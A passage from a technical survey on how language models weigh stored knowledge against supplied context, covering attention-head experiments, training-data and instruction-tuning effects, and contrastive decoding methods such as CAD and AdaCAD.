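To find the responsible heads, the researchers kept the picture the same and patched activations between the two questions. Between 2.5 and 4.8 percent of heads strongly affected the answer, and most were in the second half of the network. Some changed how information flowed, and others directly raised the score of a colour word.

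Ablation removes a component to test whether the model needs it, whereas patching tests whether the component's output is enough to shift an answer. Removing the whole group of heads changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers about the usual colour, for instance from red to blue, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers about the visible colour. These figures cover only cases where the unaltered model had answered both questions correctly.

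Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need extra processing to use stored knowledge. The models may also use the heads to follow the word "usually", so removing the heads might make a model ignore that word and simply describe the picture. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same heads make a model answer "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged bird in the picture has.

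In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied errors of that kind, such as calling a blue banana yellow, in ten models. Models that answered wrongly encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly. Similarly, Vo and colleagues trained a classifier that could read the number of legs from the output of vision encoders. In both cases, the information reached the network, but the models failed to use it correctly.

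Ortu, Jin and colleagues, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, also found a small set of heads that mediate conflicts between pictures and common sense, and could steer models by changing those heads. But not every model favors the picture. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* tested pictures that contradicted a written statement. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture 9.2 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 80.7 percent. The competing answer came from the prompt rather than from memory, so the result doesn't directly contradict the strawberry experiment.

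### Whether text shows the same asymmetry

The evidence from text is mixed. Reversing one memory head in Pythia-1.4B made the model give the context's answer in most cases, but amplifying that head did little to make it give the remembered answer. This resembles the pattern in images, where the model gives the context's answer once a few heads stop promoting the prior.

Pruning worked about equally well in both directions, with average gains of 44.0 points for memory and 38.5 for context. The asymmetry reversed with the false paragraphs in Gemma-2B, where removing almost any layer helped the remembered answer. The answer that depends on more of the network therefore seems to vary with how strongly the text supports the false claim.

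None of these text experiments kept the evidence the same and changed only the request, as the strawberry test did. Jeripity Venkata did this with false sentences, but measured only the models' answers. Removing heads under both requests would be a closer comparison.

### Steering along one direction

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied models that were told whether to answer from the context or from prior knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction in the model's internal vectors was enough to control which one the model used.

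A vector's value along a direction is a single number. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the model's current vector, this number is w · h, the sum of the products of their entries. To set it to a chosen value v without changing anything else, a researcher replaces h with

h + (v − w · h) w

For example, with h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along w is 2.6. Setting it to −1 gives (0.84, −1.88). Vectors in a real model have thousands of entries, and this operation leaves their components at right angles to w unchanged.

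The same direction worked on three datasets in Llama, including one about arithmetic, and the study found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Models that were better at the task tended to show a larger difference between the two instructions along this direction. Adjusting the value along it also brought some models up to or above their normal performance.

This seems at odds with the finding that heads change roles from one prompt to the next. The two findings would be compatible if many heads respond to a shared signal about which source to use, because a head could then act differently when that signal or another part of its input changes. But the direction represents a choice that the instructions make explicit. A model that ignores a document without being told which source to trust may do so for other reasons.

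### When repetition changes the answer

Repeating a false sentence can also change the answer. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a standard transformer does not count each copy as fresh evidence. If it did, enough copies would outweigh any prior.

Their proof starts from the output of one attention head, which is a weighted average of vectors v from the positions it attends to:

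Σ eˢ v / Σ eˢ

Here s is the attention score for each position. Adding copies of the same statement increases both sums, eventually in proportion, so their ratio approaches a limit. Suppose a question and a statement have ten tokens each and every token gets equal attention. The statement receives 50 percent of the attention with one copy, 91 percent with ten copies and 99 percent with a hundred, so the last 90 copies add only 8 percentage points.

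Real scores also depend on the distance between tokens. Many models use rotary position embedding, which makes this dependence a combination of a fixed number of regular waves, so the average over many copies still approaches a limit. Hu and colleagues show that if one layer's output stabilizes in this way, the next layer's does too, and so on through to the final probabilities.

The limit varies by question. If it favours the stated answer, enough copies will make the model switch, but if it favours the remembered answer, adding copies will never produce a lasting switch. Hu and colleagues observed both outcomes in real models. Some answers changed immediately, and others changed only after many repetitions.

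The proof assumes an unlimited context window and internal vectors that stay within a fixed size, and it covers only exact repetition. A paragraph with new details, or a second source, could still change an answer that repetition does not change.

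## How training sets the balance between memory and context

Next-word prediction trains a model both to recall facts and to copy them from the context. When a biography first mentions that someone was born in Roseville, the model can predict "Roseville" only if it has stored that fact. If the biography mentions the birthplace again, the model can also copy it from the earlier sentence. Documents that repeat facts therefore train both skills, but next-word prediction includes no explicit rule about which to use when memory and context conflict.

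The training text might indirectly determine how a model balances memory and context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues studied which properties of the data let a network both store answers in its weights and learn them from its input, but their networks only sorted items into classes. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues extended the question to models that write text.

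### Fifty thousand invented people

The researchers invented 50,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university and subject of study. A program turned these details into biographies using stock sentences such as "Annika Klara Wickizer was welcomed into the world in Roseville, CA." The training text, test documents and test questions all used different stock sentences, so a model could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

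The model had only eight layers and took four to six hours to train on one processor, so the researchers could train it many times, changing one property of the text each time. They tested whether it could recall a detail without a document, whether it could read a detail about an unfamiliar person from a document, and which answer it gave when a document contradicted the training data about a person.

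| Training text | Recall | Reading | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once per document | Learned | Not learned | Memory |
| Each fact twice, always consistent | Learned | Learned | Context |
| Each fact twice, 1% of first mentions wrong | Learned | Learned, then mostly lost | Context at first, memory later |
| The same, with some people far more common than others | Strong for common people, weak for rare ones | Mostly kept | Memory for common people, context for rare ones |

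Because each fact appeared only once per training document, earlier text never helped the model predict a detail, and the model never learned to retrieve facts from context. So when the context contradicted a fact it had memorized, it could only give the memorized answer.

For the second version, the researchers wrote two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people and shuffled all six into one document. Mixing the people stopped the model from just copying the last university mentioned. The model now learned both to read answers from the context and to recall them from memory, and it learned to read first. Kim and colleagues suggest that reading came first because one copying mechanism works for every person, while recall requires the model to store details about each person and a way to retrieve them.

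This model consistently followed the document when it conflicted with the model's memory, even though that memory was strong. Without a document, the model gave the final token of the right answer an average probability of 0.998. A strong prior is therefore not enough to cause prior override, and the model must also have learned to rely on that prior over the context.

### One error in a hundred

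The researchers replaced 1 percent of the details in the first paragraph about each person with random ones and left the second paragraph correct. This was enough to teach the model to prefer its memory over documents that contradicted it. Early in training, the model still followed those documents, but it switched to the remembered answer as its recall became reliable.

Kim and colleagues explain the switch by noting that copying from the first paragraph can be right at most 99 percent of the time, so memory becomes the better guide once the model recalls facts more reliably than that. The position of the errors must have helped too. First paragraphs rarely contradicted a well-learned fact in training, but when they did, memory was always right, because the second paragraph always gave the original details. In real text, memory is sometimes wrong, since a document may contradict common knowledge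 because it is newer.

The switch also made the model worse at using its context. By the end of training, it could correctly extract details about unfamiliar people from the document only 31.5 percent of the time. Its attention had moved from the answer in the document to the person's name in the question, which it would use to retrieve a stored fact. This happened even for people it had never encountered, so it answered incorrectly from memory, where it had no facts about them, even though the correct answers were in its context.

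### Common people and rare people

In these first experiments, every person appeared about equally often. Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people rarely, so the researchers next made each person's frequency inversely proportional to their rank. With 50,000 people, the most common 5 percent account for about 74 percent of all mentions and the rarest 5 percent for less than half a percent.

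| First mentions that are wrong | Reading accuracy, equal frequencies (%) | Reading accuracy, skewed frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

Training on rare people preserves the model's ability to answer from context because the model never learns their details well enough to rely on memory instead. When a document contradicted what the model had learned about the most common 5 percent of people, the model came to answer mostly from memory. For the rarest 5 percent, it followed the document throughout training, even though it could correctly recall some of their details.

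This resembles a pattern in commercial models, which Jeripity Venkata found to follow documents less often on well-known subjects. The skew produced the effect only when some first mentions were also wrong. The researchers grouped facts by the probability the model gave them without a document, then measured how often the model kept them when a document contradicted them. With 1 percent of first mentions wrong, the fitted rate was 33 percentage points higher at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0. Without errors, the difference was about 2 points.

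The balance was easy to upset. With a weaker skew, the model used the context less as training went on, and with a much stronger one, most people appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. When the researchers doubled the number of people to 100,000 in the version with consistent repetition, the network never developed reliable recall. The 1 percent figure therefore applies only to this small network and this text, and a larger model trained on the web might need more errors or fewer.

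Training also affected how well researchers could steer the finished model. Kim and colleagues found the attention heads that contributed most to reading from the context and doubled their output, much as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had adjusted heads in Pythia. In a model trained on consistent text with skewed frequencies, this raised the context-following rate for people who appeared often in training from 69.5 to 81.8 percent. In a model trained with 1 percent errors, the rate rose from 1.8 percent but reached only 17.5 percent.

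### The same pattern in real models

EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models saved throughout training, which let Kim and colleagues test how the models' answers to questions about capital cities changed. Pythia-6.9B learned to read capitals from a prompt before it could recall them, and at first it followed prompts that contradicted the facts. It later shifted towards its memory but could still read the capitals of invented countries from the prompt. Smaller Pythia models and Olmo-7B, another open model, showed a similar shift, and the largest Pythia models favoured memory most strongly by the end of training.

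The match suggests that repetition, errors and frequencies in Pythia's training data caused the shift, but doesn't show that they did, because nobody changed those properties. The paper warns developers that removing duplicates and balancing topics may weaken the skills a model needs. Its experiments varied repetition within documents, so they are weak evidence about removing duplicate documents.

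Developers then usually instruction-tune a model, which means training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The table shows how tuning on Tulu, a public collection of such pairs, changed two models' answers when the context contradicted what they had learned about capitals.

| Model | Remembered answers, before / after (%) | Context answers, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8 / 18.3 | 5.3 / 77.7 |
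| Olmo-7B | 55.1 / 21.4 | 38.9 / 71.6 |

Instruction tuning evidently made both models follow the prompt far more often. Fouilhé and colleagues found an exception in the Ministral-3 family. Comparing only the start and end of training also can't show what happens in between.

### A rise and a fall

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on the Tulu, Alpaca and UltraChat datasets, testing the models every 50 steps. The test documents included a biography in which Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa and a report that Afghanistan moved its capital to Herat after an earthquake in 2030. They also used the altered proverbs from Memo Trap.

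Llama2-7B's context-following rate rose from 30 to 60 percent during tuning on Tulu, then fell to around 35 percent. The rate climbed from 40 to almost 90 percent on documents about altered world events before it began to decline, and it peaked at about 70 percent on the proverbs. The researchers saw the same rise and fall across the three models and three collections, and called it context-parametric inversion.

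The final rate for Llama2-7B was still slightly higher than the initial one, so this result is compatible with the gains Kim and colleagues measured. A model can follow documents more after tuning than it did before, but less than it did partway through. Both teams tuned Pythia-6.9B on Tulu.

A developer could easily miss the decline, because the average score on four standard tests continued to rise. One of these was SQuAD, whose passages agree with the facts, so a model that increasingly answers from memory can still do well on it. The decline also began too early to be ordinary overfitting, since performance on the proverbs peaked well before Llama2-7B had gone through the data once. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

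### The examples responsible

New facts learned during tuning could explain the fall if they contradicted the test documents. To check this, Goyal and colleagues removed the 5 percent of Alpaca that named countries or capitals, then tested Llama2-7B on altered capitals. The rate still rose and then fell. The model increasingly relied on its memory in general, including for facts that the tuning data did not mention.

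Tuning only on the Alpaca examples that come with a context, about 30 percent of the dataset, produced the same decline. Tuning on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word, did too. A shortage of examples with a context therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline.

The balance depended on whether the model needed the context during training. A model that already knows which country Lionel Messi plays for can answer that question without reading the overview of his career that comes with it. Other examples need the context only at the start. To list the top scorers from a country named in the context, a model has to use the country to find the first name. Training then supplies the correct first name, and the model can infer the rest of the list from it, which is the same shortcut that underlies exposure bias in translation.

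The researchers measured how well the model could predict each response without its context and removed the most predictable quarter of the examples. Llama2-7B's context-following rate then barely fell during tuning on Alpaca and did not fall at all on SQuAD. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the filter kept many ordinary examples with contexts and removed mainly those the model could answer from memory.

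Training on the filtered data gave lower scores on the standard tests than training on the full Alpaca data, which is unsurprising because the filter removed so much of it. Many datasets also don't separate the context from the question, so a developer could not easily measure how much each response depends on the context.

### Why the direction reverses

Goyal and colleagues analysed a network with one layer and one attention head to explain why such examples do little harm early in tuning and more later. The network receives a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", and divides its attention between the context and the subject. The context contributes the answer it contains, and the subject contributes any answer the network has stored about it.

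Training moves attention in whichever direction makes the right answer more likely. With only two possible answers, and apart from a constant, the size of that push towards the context is

a(1 − a) × (C − M) × (1 − p)

Here a is the share of attention on the context, and p is the probability of the right answer. C and M measure, in logits, how strongly the context and the memory favour the right answer over the wrong one. The push is negative when M is greater than C, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

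The paper's example uses two sentences, one about Emmy's love of playing the violin and the other about Einstein's. Information about Emmy comes only from the context, but the model's weights already store information about Einstein. Suppose C is 3 for both, while M is 0 for Emmy and 8 for Einstein. The table omits a(1 − a), which is the same for both.

| Attention on the context | Emmy: probability of "violin" | Emmy: push | Einstein: probability of "violin" | Einstein: push |
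|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | +0.55 | 0.996 | −0.02 |
| 95% | 0.95 | +0.16 | 0.96 | −0.19 |

At 50 percent, the model is already almost certain about Einstein, so that example has little influence, and the example about Emmy moves attention towards the context. By 95 percent, the model has mostly learned to answer about Emmy, but it has become less certain about Einstein because it now pays less attention to memory, the better source for that answer. With equal numbers of both examples, training now moves attention back towards memory overall.

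The two pushes cancel when about 93 percent of attention is on the context. If training changed only this setting, in small steps, attention would rise to 93 percent and stay there. The formal proof covers the first two updates and holds for a suitable learning rate, which in this example would have to be large enough to carry attention past 93 percent. The proof therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but a decline over hundreds of steps needs a further explanation.

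Another result in the paper offers a possible cause. If training can also change what the subject contributes, the network starts to memorise answers about people like Emmy. Once it has stored her instrument, her sentence also pulls attention towards memory. In the example, if half of the Emmy sentences became like Einstein's, the balance point would fall from 93 to 79 percent. Adding examples with no context, which test only recall, also strengthens the push towards the subject.

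Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, as the analysis predicts. The researchers don't treat this as proof, because in a deep network information from the context spreads to other positions. They also tried updating only the query and key matrices, which determine attention. This should limit how many new facts the model memorises. It helped on the altered world events but not on the biographies or proverbs.

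### The effect of chat formatting

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related loss that depends on the format of the prompt. Chat models receive input in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park within long, unrelated text, then checked how many of the sentence's key words eight open models could reproduce.

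Most of the instruction-tuned models did worse than their untuned versions, but they did much better without the template, so tuning had not destroyed their ability to find the sentence. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1 percent of the key words with the template and 95.8 percent without it.

With the template in place, the models paid less attention to the user's text and more to the reply. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reduced selected heads' attention to everything except the user's text. Llama-2-13B-Chat's score rose to 93.8 percent, closing a little under half of the gap. They chose the best of six strengths for this reduction using the same test, so the improvement is probably an overestimate. On DROP, a set of questions that require sorting or arithmetic as well as reading, the score fell slightly.

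A test with a hidden sentence is easier to interpret than one with an altered fact, but the hidden sentence doesn't contradict a stored fact. A model that misses it has therefore failed to retrieve information and has not necessarily preferred its prior. Even so, Wang and colleagues suspect the same cause as Goyal and colleagues, which is tuning on examples that a model can answer without the user's text.

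One way to estimate how many examples in a tuning collection depend on the context is to measure how much attention each response gives to the user's messages. With a threshold of 60 percent, this method classed only 10 percent of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18 percent in UltraChat and 23 percent in WizardLM as context-dependent. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and for WizardLM it falls from 34 percent at a threshold of 50 percent to 6 percent at a threshold of 80 percent.

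The template might account for some of the decline that Goyal and colleagues found, since they tested the models with each collection's template. Testing the same partly tuned models without the template would show how much.

### A marker for questions that need the context

Wang and colleagues used their attention measure to design a remedy. They marked context-dependent instructions with a special token, then tuned models in the usual way. A user can then add the token to any request that the model should answer from the supplied text.

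The paper tests this with three models and three tuning collections. Accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest improvement was in finding the hidden sentence, where Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT rose from 34 to 70 percent. The paper describes the gains on simple reading tasks as consistent, though one model got slightly worse at finding the hidden sentence and another at QuAC, a set of more open-ended reading questions.

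GPT-4's average rating of the responses' general quality fell in three of the nine combinations. For Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, it fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The researchers think the token may also teach the model the style of the examples that carry it, especially when there are few such examples.

The researchers could probably have chosen the examples better. As they note, whether a response depends on its context varies with what a model already knows. But they used one model with 1.1 billion parameters to choose the examples for all three models. The larger models may have known many answers that the smaller one did not.

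### Training on documents that contradict memory

A more direct remedy is to add documents with false answers to the tuning data and train the model to give those answers. If a document names Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, a model that relies on memory will miss the target answer. In the earlier example's terms, M is then −8, and with 95 percent of attention on the context, the push towards the context is +0.87. That is more than four times as strong as the opposite pull in the Einstein example, so a modest number of such documents could have a large effect.

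Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding passages with swapped answers to the training data, using the method of Longpre and colleagues. On Alpaca, where the additions equaled 10 percent of the original data, Llama2-7B followed the altered biographies much more often. It did no better on the proverbs, so it had learned to follow one kind of contradiction rather than contexts in general. On Tulu, where the additions equaled 1 percent, even the improvement on biographies was minimal.

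The additions to Alpaca also reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76 to 62 percent. This is surprising because SQuAD tests whether a model can find answers in a passage, a skill the new data should have helped it practise. The researchers attribute the drop to the training discouraging factual answers. A model could reduce its errors on swapped passages partly by avoiding the answer it remembers, which would hurt it on passages that are true. The smaller additions to Tulu caused no significant change on SQuAD.

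Researchers still train models on counterfactual data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* adds examples from a dataset called ConFiQA to its training, partly to counter the growing reliance on memory that Goyal and colleagues described. The reasoning is that repeated exposure to cases where memory is wrong should teach a model to use the retrieved text.

Training on true documents also has drawbacks. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on datasets whose answers depend on a supplied context. The model became more faithful and better at those tasks, partly because it had not been following the researchers' instruction template beforehand. But its instruction-following score fell by 37.9 percent. Such datasets tend to have short answers, which could make a chatbot seem less helpful, but the score still fell considerably when the researchers compared responses of similar length.

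That result suggests that a model can get better at using one kind of context, such as a document, while getting worse at using another, such as an instruction. For example, when a user asks for a friendly explanation of a contract, a short phrase copied from the contract is faithful to the document but ignores most of the request.

### Adjusting the balance after pretraining

Kim and colleagues tried to shift the balance by varying how reliable the documents were during post-training. They used 1,000 people and 500 training steps, far fewer than in the original training. A model first trained on text with 1 percent errors relied less on its memory after further training on consistent documents. A model first trained on consistent text relied more on its memory after further training on documents with errors, particularly for facts it was confident about.

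They suggest that developers match this training to the documents a model will receive. A system that searches the web could train on less reliable documents, and one that uses a curated legal or medical database could train on consistent ones. But in the earlier experiments, more errors during pretraining also made the model worse at reading about unfamiliar people. The evidence is also limited to invented biographies and a very small network.

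Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for choosing the better source. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples both answers based on memory and answers based on retrieved documents. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding documents for a question and adding them to the prompt. The method is meant to train the model to resist misleading documents and still use helpful ones.

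The table shows the accuracy Lin and colleagues report on a part of ConFiQA with misleading documents. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt, no further training | 8.1 |
| GRPO with documents | 19.7 |
| Question alone, no further training | 25.8 |
| The new method | 37.3 |

Without further training, the misleading documents reduced accuracy from 25.8 to 8.1 percent. Standard reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss, but the model was still less accurate than if it had received no documents. The paper attributes the remaining shortfall to training that focuses on reasoning from the context and neglects the model's stored knowledge. With the new method, the model was more accurate with the misleading documents than it had originally been from memory alone.

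*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses ConFiQA's false documents to train a model to give up its remembered answers, whereas Lin and colleagues use them to test whether a model can keep those answers. A model that always follows documents would do well by the first standard and badly by the second. To meet both, it would need some indication of whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one, either from the wording of the request or from an explicit signal like the token Wang and colleagues added.

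## Decoding methods that subtract the prior

A developer can counter the prior without retraining the model by changing how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Running the model without the context gives the prior, so the program can lower the probability of words that are likely under the prior. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much they subtract and when.

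### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues call their method context-aware decoding, or CAD. For each token, it runs the model once with the context and once without, then picks from a new distribution:

q(y) ∝ p_ctx(y) × (p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y))^a = p_ctx(y)^(1+a) / p_pri(y)^a

Here p_ctx(y) is the probability of y with the context, p_pri(y) is its prior probability, and ∝ means the results need rescaling to add up to 1. The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), so CAD favours words that the context made more likely. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

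In the running example, the document doubled B's probability but left A ahead. The table applies CAD with a = 1.

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Weight | CAD probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 0.7 = 0.36 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.08 |

The model now answers B. At strength a, the odds of B over A are 0.8 × 2.8^a, where 0.8 is the ratio of their probabilities with the document and 2.8 is the factor by which the document shifted the odds. B becomes more likely than A once a exceeds log 1.25 / log 2.8, or about 0.22.

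In effect, CAD counts the document's evidence 1 + a times. With a = 1, the model answers as a Bayesian would after reading two independent documents that each shifted the odds by a factor of 2.8. This is useful if the task is to report the document's answer, but the formula doesn't depend on whether the document is right. If A is true and the document is wrong, the false answer still gets a probability of 0.64.

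Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for tests in which the context contradicts what a model has learned. NQ-Swap contains Natural Questions passages with the answers swapped, and NQ the original passages.

| Ordinary decoding / CAD | Memo Trap (% correct) | NQ (% correct) | NQ-Swap (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 / 41.0 | 29.4 / 35.5 | 14.7 / 29.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 / 50.6 | 23.8 / 34.0 | 9.6 / 37.7 |
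| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 / 88.7 | 85.5 / 82.5 | 73.0 / 77.1 |

With CAD, LLaMA-30B gave the swapped answer nearly four times as often, but it still failed to give it more than 60 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the original passages also rose by 10 points, so some of the gain may have come from better use of passages in general. FLAN-T5, whose instruction tuning included NQ, did far better without CAD than the other models with it. In the OPT family, CAD helped larger models more on the proverbs and swapped answers, which fits other evidence that larger models rely more on their priors.

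For summaries, the researchers used a = 0.5. Given an obituary of an Irish actor called Lally, the model named him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82 under ordinary decoding, but kept to details in the article under CAD. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles.

However, the comparison used random sampling, which itself adds errors. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding instead and found no gain from CAD on the same set of articles with Llama3-70B. CAD did improve that model's summaries of meetings and other dialogue, raising their score on a different consistency measure from 77 to 84.

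The method needs more computation because it runs the model a second time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, put the amount at twice that of ordinary greedy decoding.

### Related methods for dialogue, images and translation

Researchers had already used similar subtractions elsewhere. Mutual-information objectives for chatbots penalise replies that are likely whatever the user wrote, which makes replies more varied. Coherence boosting compares the model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from a shortened version, so that the model makes more use of the earlier parts.

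Many image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. Classifier-free guidance steers them towards a caption with almost the same formula as CAD, as Shi and colleagues point out:

(1 + a) × (noise predicted with the caption) − a × (noise predicted without it)

Visual contrastive decoding applies the idea to models that describe pictures. It compares a model's output probabilities given the original picture with those given a distorted copy.

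As a grows, CAD comes closer to choosing by PMI alone, which can favour words that are still very unlikely. Suppose the document raises a stray word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. With a = 1, its weight is 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1, more than B's 0.8, so CAD would choose it even though its probability with the document is only 1 percent.

A method for translation avoids this problem by subtracting the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023), each word's score is

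log(p(y | source) − 0.7 × p(y | random source))

The random source is another sentence from the same test set, used as a substitute for having no source. A word with a probability of 0.6 under both sources gets 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18 before the logarithm. A word with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 gets 0.293, so it ranks higher. A translation detached from its source should lose much of its score, because it is about as likely under one source as another. But a stray word can never score above its original probability.

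Source contrast may not stop a system from writing English when the user wants Zulu. The English can still follow the source closely, which makes it unlikely given a random source, so source contrast subtracts little from its probability. The researchers therefore added a language contrast, which subtracts a tenth of the probability a word would have if the instruction asked for English or the source language.

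They tested both contrasts on M2M-100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, in 57 mostly low-resource directions. The table gives chrF2 scores, which measure how much a translation overlaps with a human reference in short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. Outputs scoring below 10 are counted as very poor and include both hallucinations and text in the wrong language.

| | Ordinary decoding | Source contrast | Source and language contrast |
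|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor outputs, all directions (%) | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Very poor outputs, low-resource group (%) | 13.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Unwanted English outputs, out of 57,684 | 260 | 375 | 88 |
| Average chrF2, all directions | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Average chrF2, high-resource pairs | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

As expected, source contrast alone did not reduce the number of outputs in unwanted English, which rose. The high-resource pairs, English-German and English-French, had almost no very poor outputs to begin with, and the subtraction slightly lowered their translation quality. The choice of random sentence hardly mattered, and using three random sentences instead of one added only 0.1 points to the average chrF2.

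Sennrich and colleagues also tried the language contrast on Llama 2 chat models, which often wrote English when asked to translate into German. Subtracting the probabilities that the model produced when prompted for English generally reduced this problem, and overall quality suffered only when the weight on the subtracted term exceeded 0.7.

### Changing the strength from word to word

Subtracting the prior at a fixed strength does the most harm when the document and the model's memory agree. Wang and colleagues showed this with Llama3-70B on two sets of questions. One set had swapped answers, and for the other they edited each passage to contain the answer the model gave from memory and counted that answer as correct.

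| Method | Swapped answers (% correct) | Answers that match memory (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, a = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

CAD changes nothing when the context leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a document also shifts the probabilities of many words unrelated to the answer, and CAD amplifies those shifts. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the 20 most likely words before and after the correction. The rank correlation was 0.56 for swapped answers and 0.57 for matching ones, so CAD reordered the words about as much when there was no conflict.

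One passage gave several facts about the stairs of the CN Tower in Toronto, and the question was how many steps the tower has. Ordinary decoding produced 1,776, the number of steps to the main deck. CAD produced text about a police officer who climbed the stairs in 1989. AdaCAD produced the expected answer, 2,579.

AdaCAD uses the CAD formula but sets the value of a separately for each token, making it equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the context. This is the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. In the running example, it is about 0.04, well below the 0.22 needed to make B the answer.

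The best method therefore depends on how often conflicts occur. Based on the figures in the table, AdaCAD beats ordinary decoding when more than about 14 percent of questions involve a swapped answer, and CAD beats AdaCAD above about 57 percent. On five ordinary datasets without swapped answers, both Llama 3 models did slightly better on average with ordinary decoding than with AdaCAD, so AdaCAD's higher overall average for these models comes entirely from the swapped answers.

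*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies CAD to only some candidate words. Its method, COIECD, is meant to find words whose surprise given the document, −log p_ctx, is far from the average surprise under the prior. At the usual setting of a = 1, those words get the full correction and the others keep their ordinary probabilities.

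The published formula doesn't quite do this. The average surprise is the same for every candidate word, so it cancels when the formula normalises the differences. At the usual settings, the remaining test depends mainly on how close the leading words' probabilities are when the model has the document. The method corrects these words only if at least two, including the top word, have more than a quarter of the top word's probability. Otherwise, it leaves the top word alone.

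In the running example, A and B are close, so COIECD corrects both and the answer becomes B. If the model had given A 0.9 and B 0.05 with the document, COIECD would have left A as the answer, even though the prior override is more severe. This may be why COIECD did no better than ordinary decoding on Llama3-70B's swapped answers. It helped more in the original tests on unaltered questions, where FLAN-T5 3B scored 46.0 percent on Natural Questions with ordinary decoding, 38.9 with CAD and 48.8 with COIECD.

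Kim and colleagues designed their method, ACD, for search systems that sometimes retrieve unhelpful passages. It blends the model's output distributions with and without the passage, giving the passage less weight if it makes the model less certain. On trivia questions with unhelpful passages, Llama2-7B scored 33.5 percent with ordinary decoding, 24.8 with CAD and 42.1 with ACD. CAD also did worst with the right passage, scoring 73.7 percent against 87.4 for ordinary decoding and 88.0 for ACD. On swapped answers, ACD did about as well as ordinary decoding.

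### Conflicting evidence about CoCoA

*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) uses three signals to decide how much weight to give the context: another measure of the difference between the model's distributions with and without it, the change in the model's uncertainty from adding it, and the gap in probability between the two most likely next words when it is included. The paper reports that Llama3-8B averaged 71.7 percent over six datasets with CoCoA, compared with 62.5 percent with AdaCAD and 60.4 percent with ordinary decoding.

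The published formula is hard to reconcile with these results. It blends the two distributions:

q(y) ∝ p_pri(y)^(1−λ) × p_ctx(y)^λ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 is ordinary decoding, so the formula can only move the model towards its prior. In the formula, λ falls as the amount of conflict increases, although the text describes it as rising. In the running example, λ is about 0.00001, so the model would practically ignore the document.

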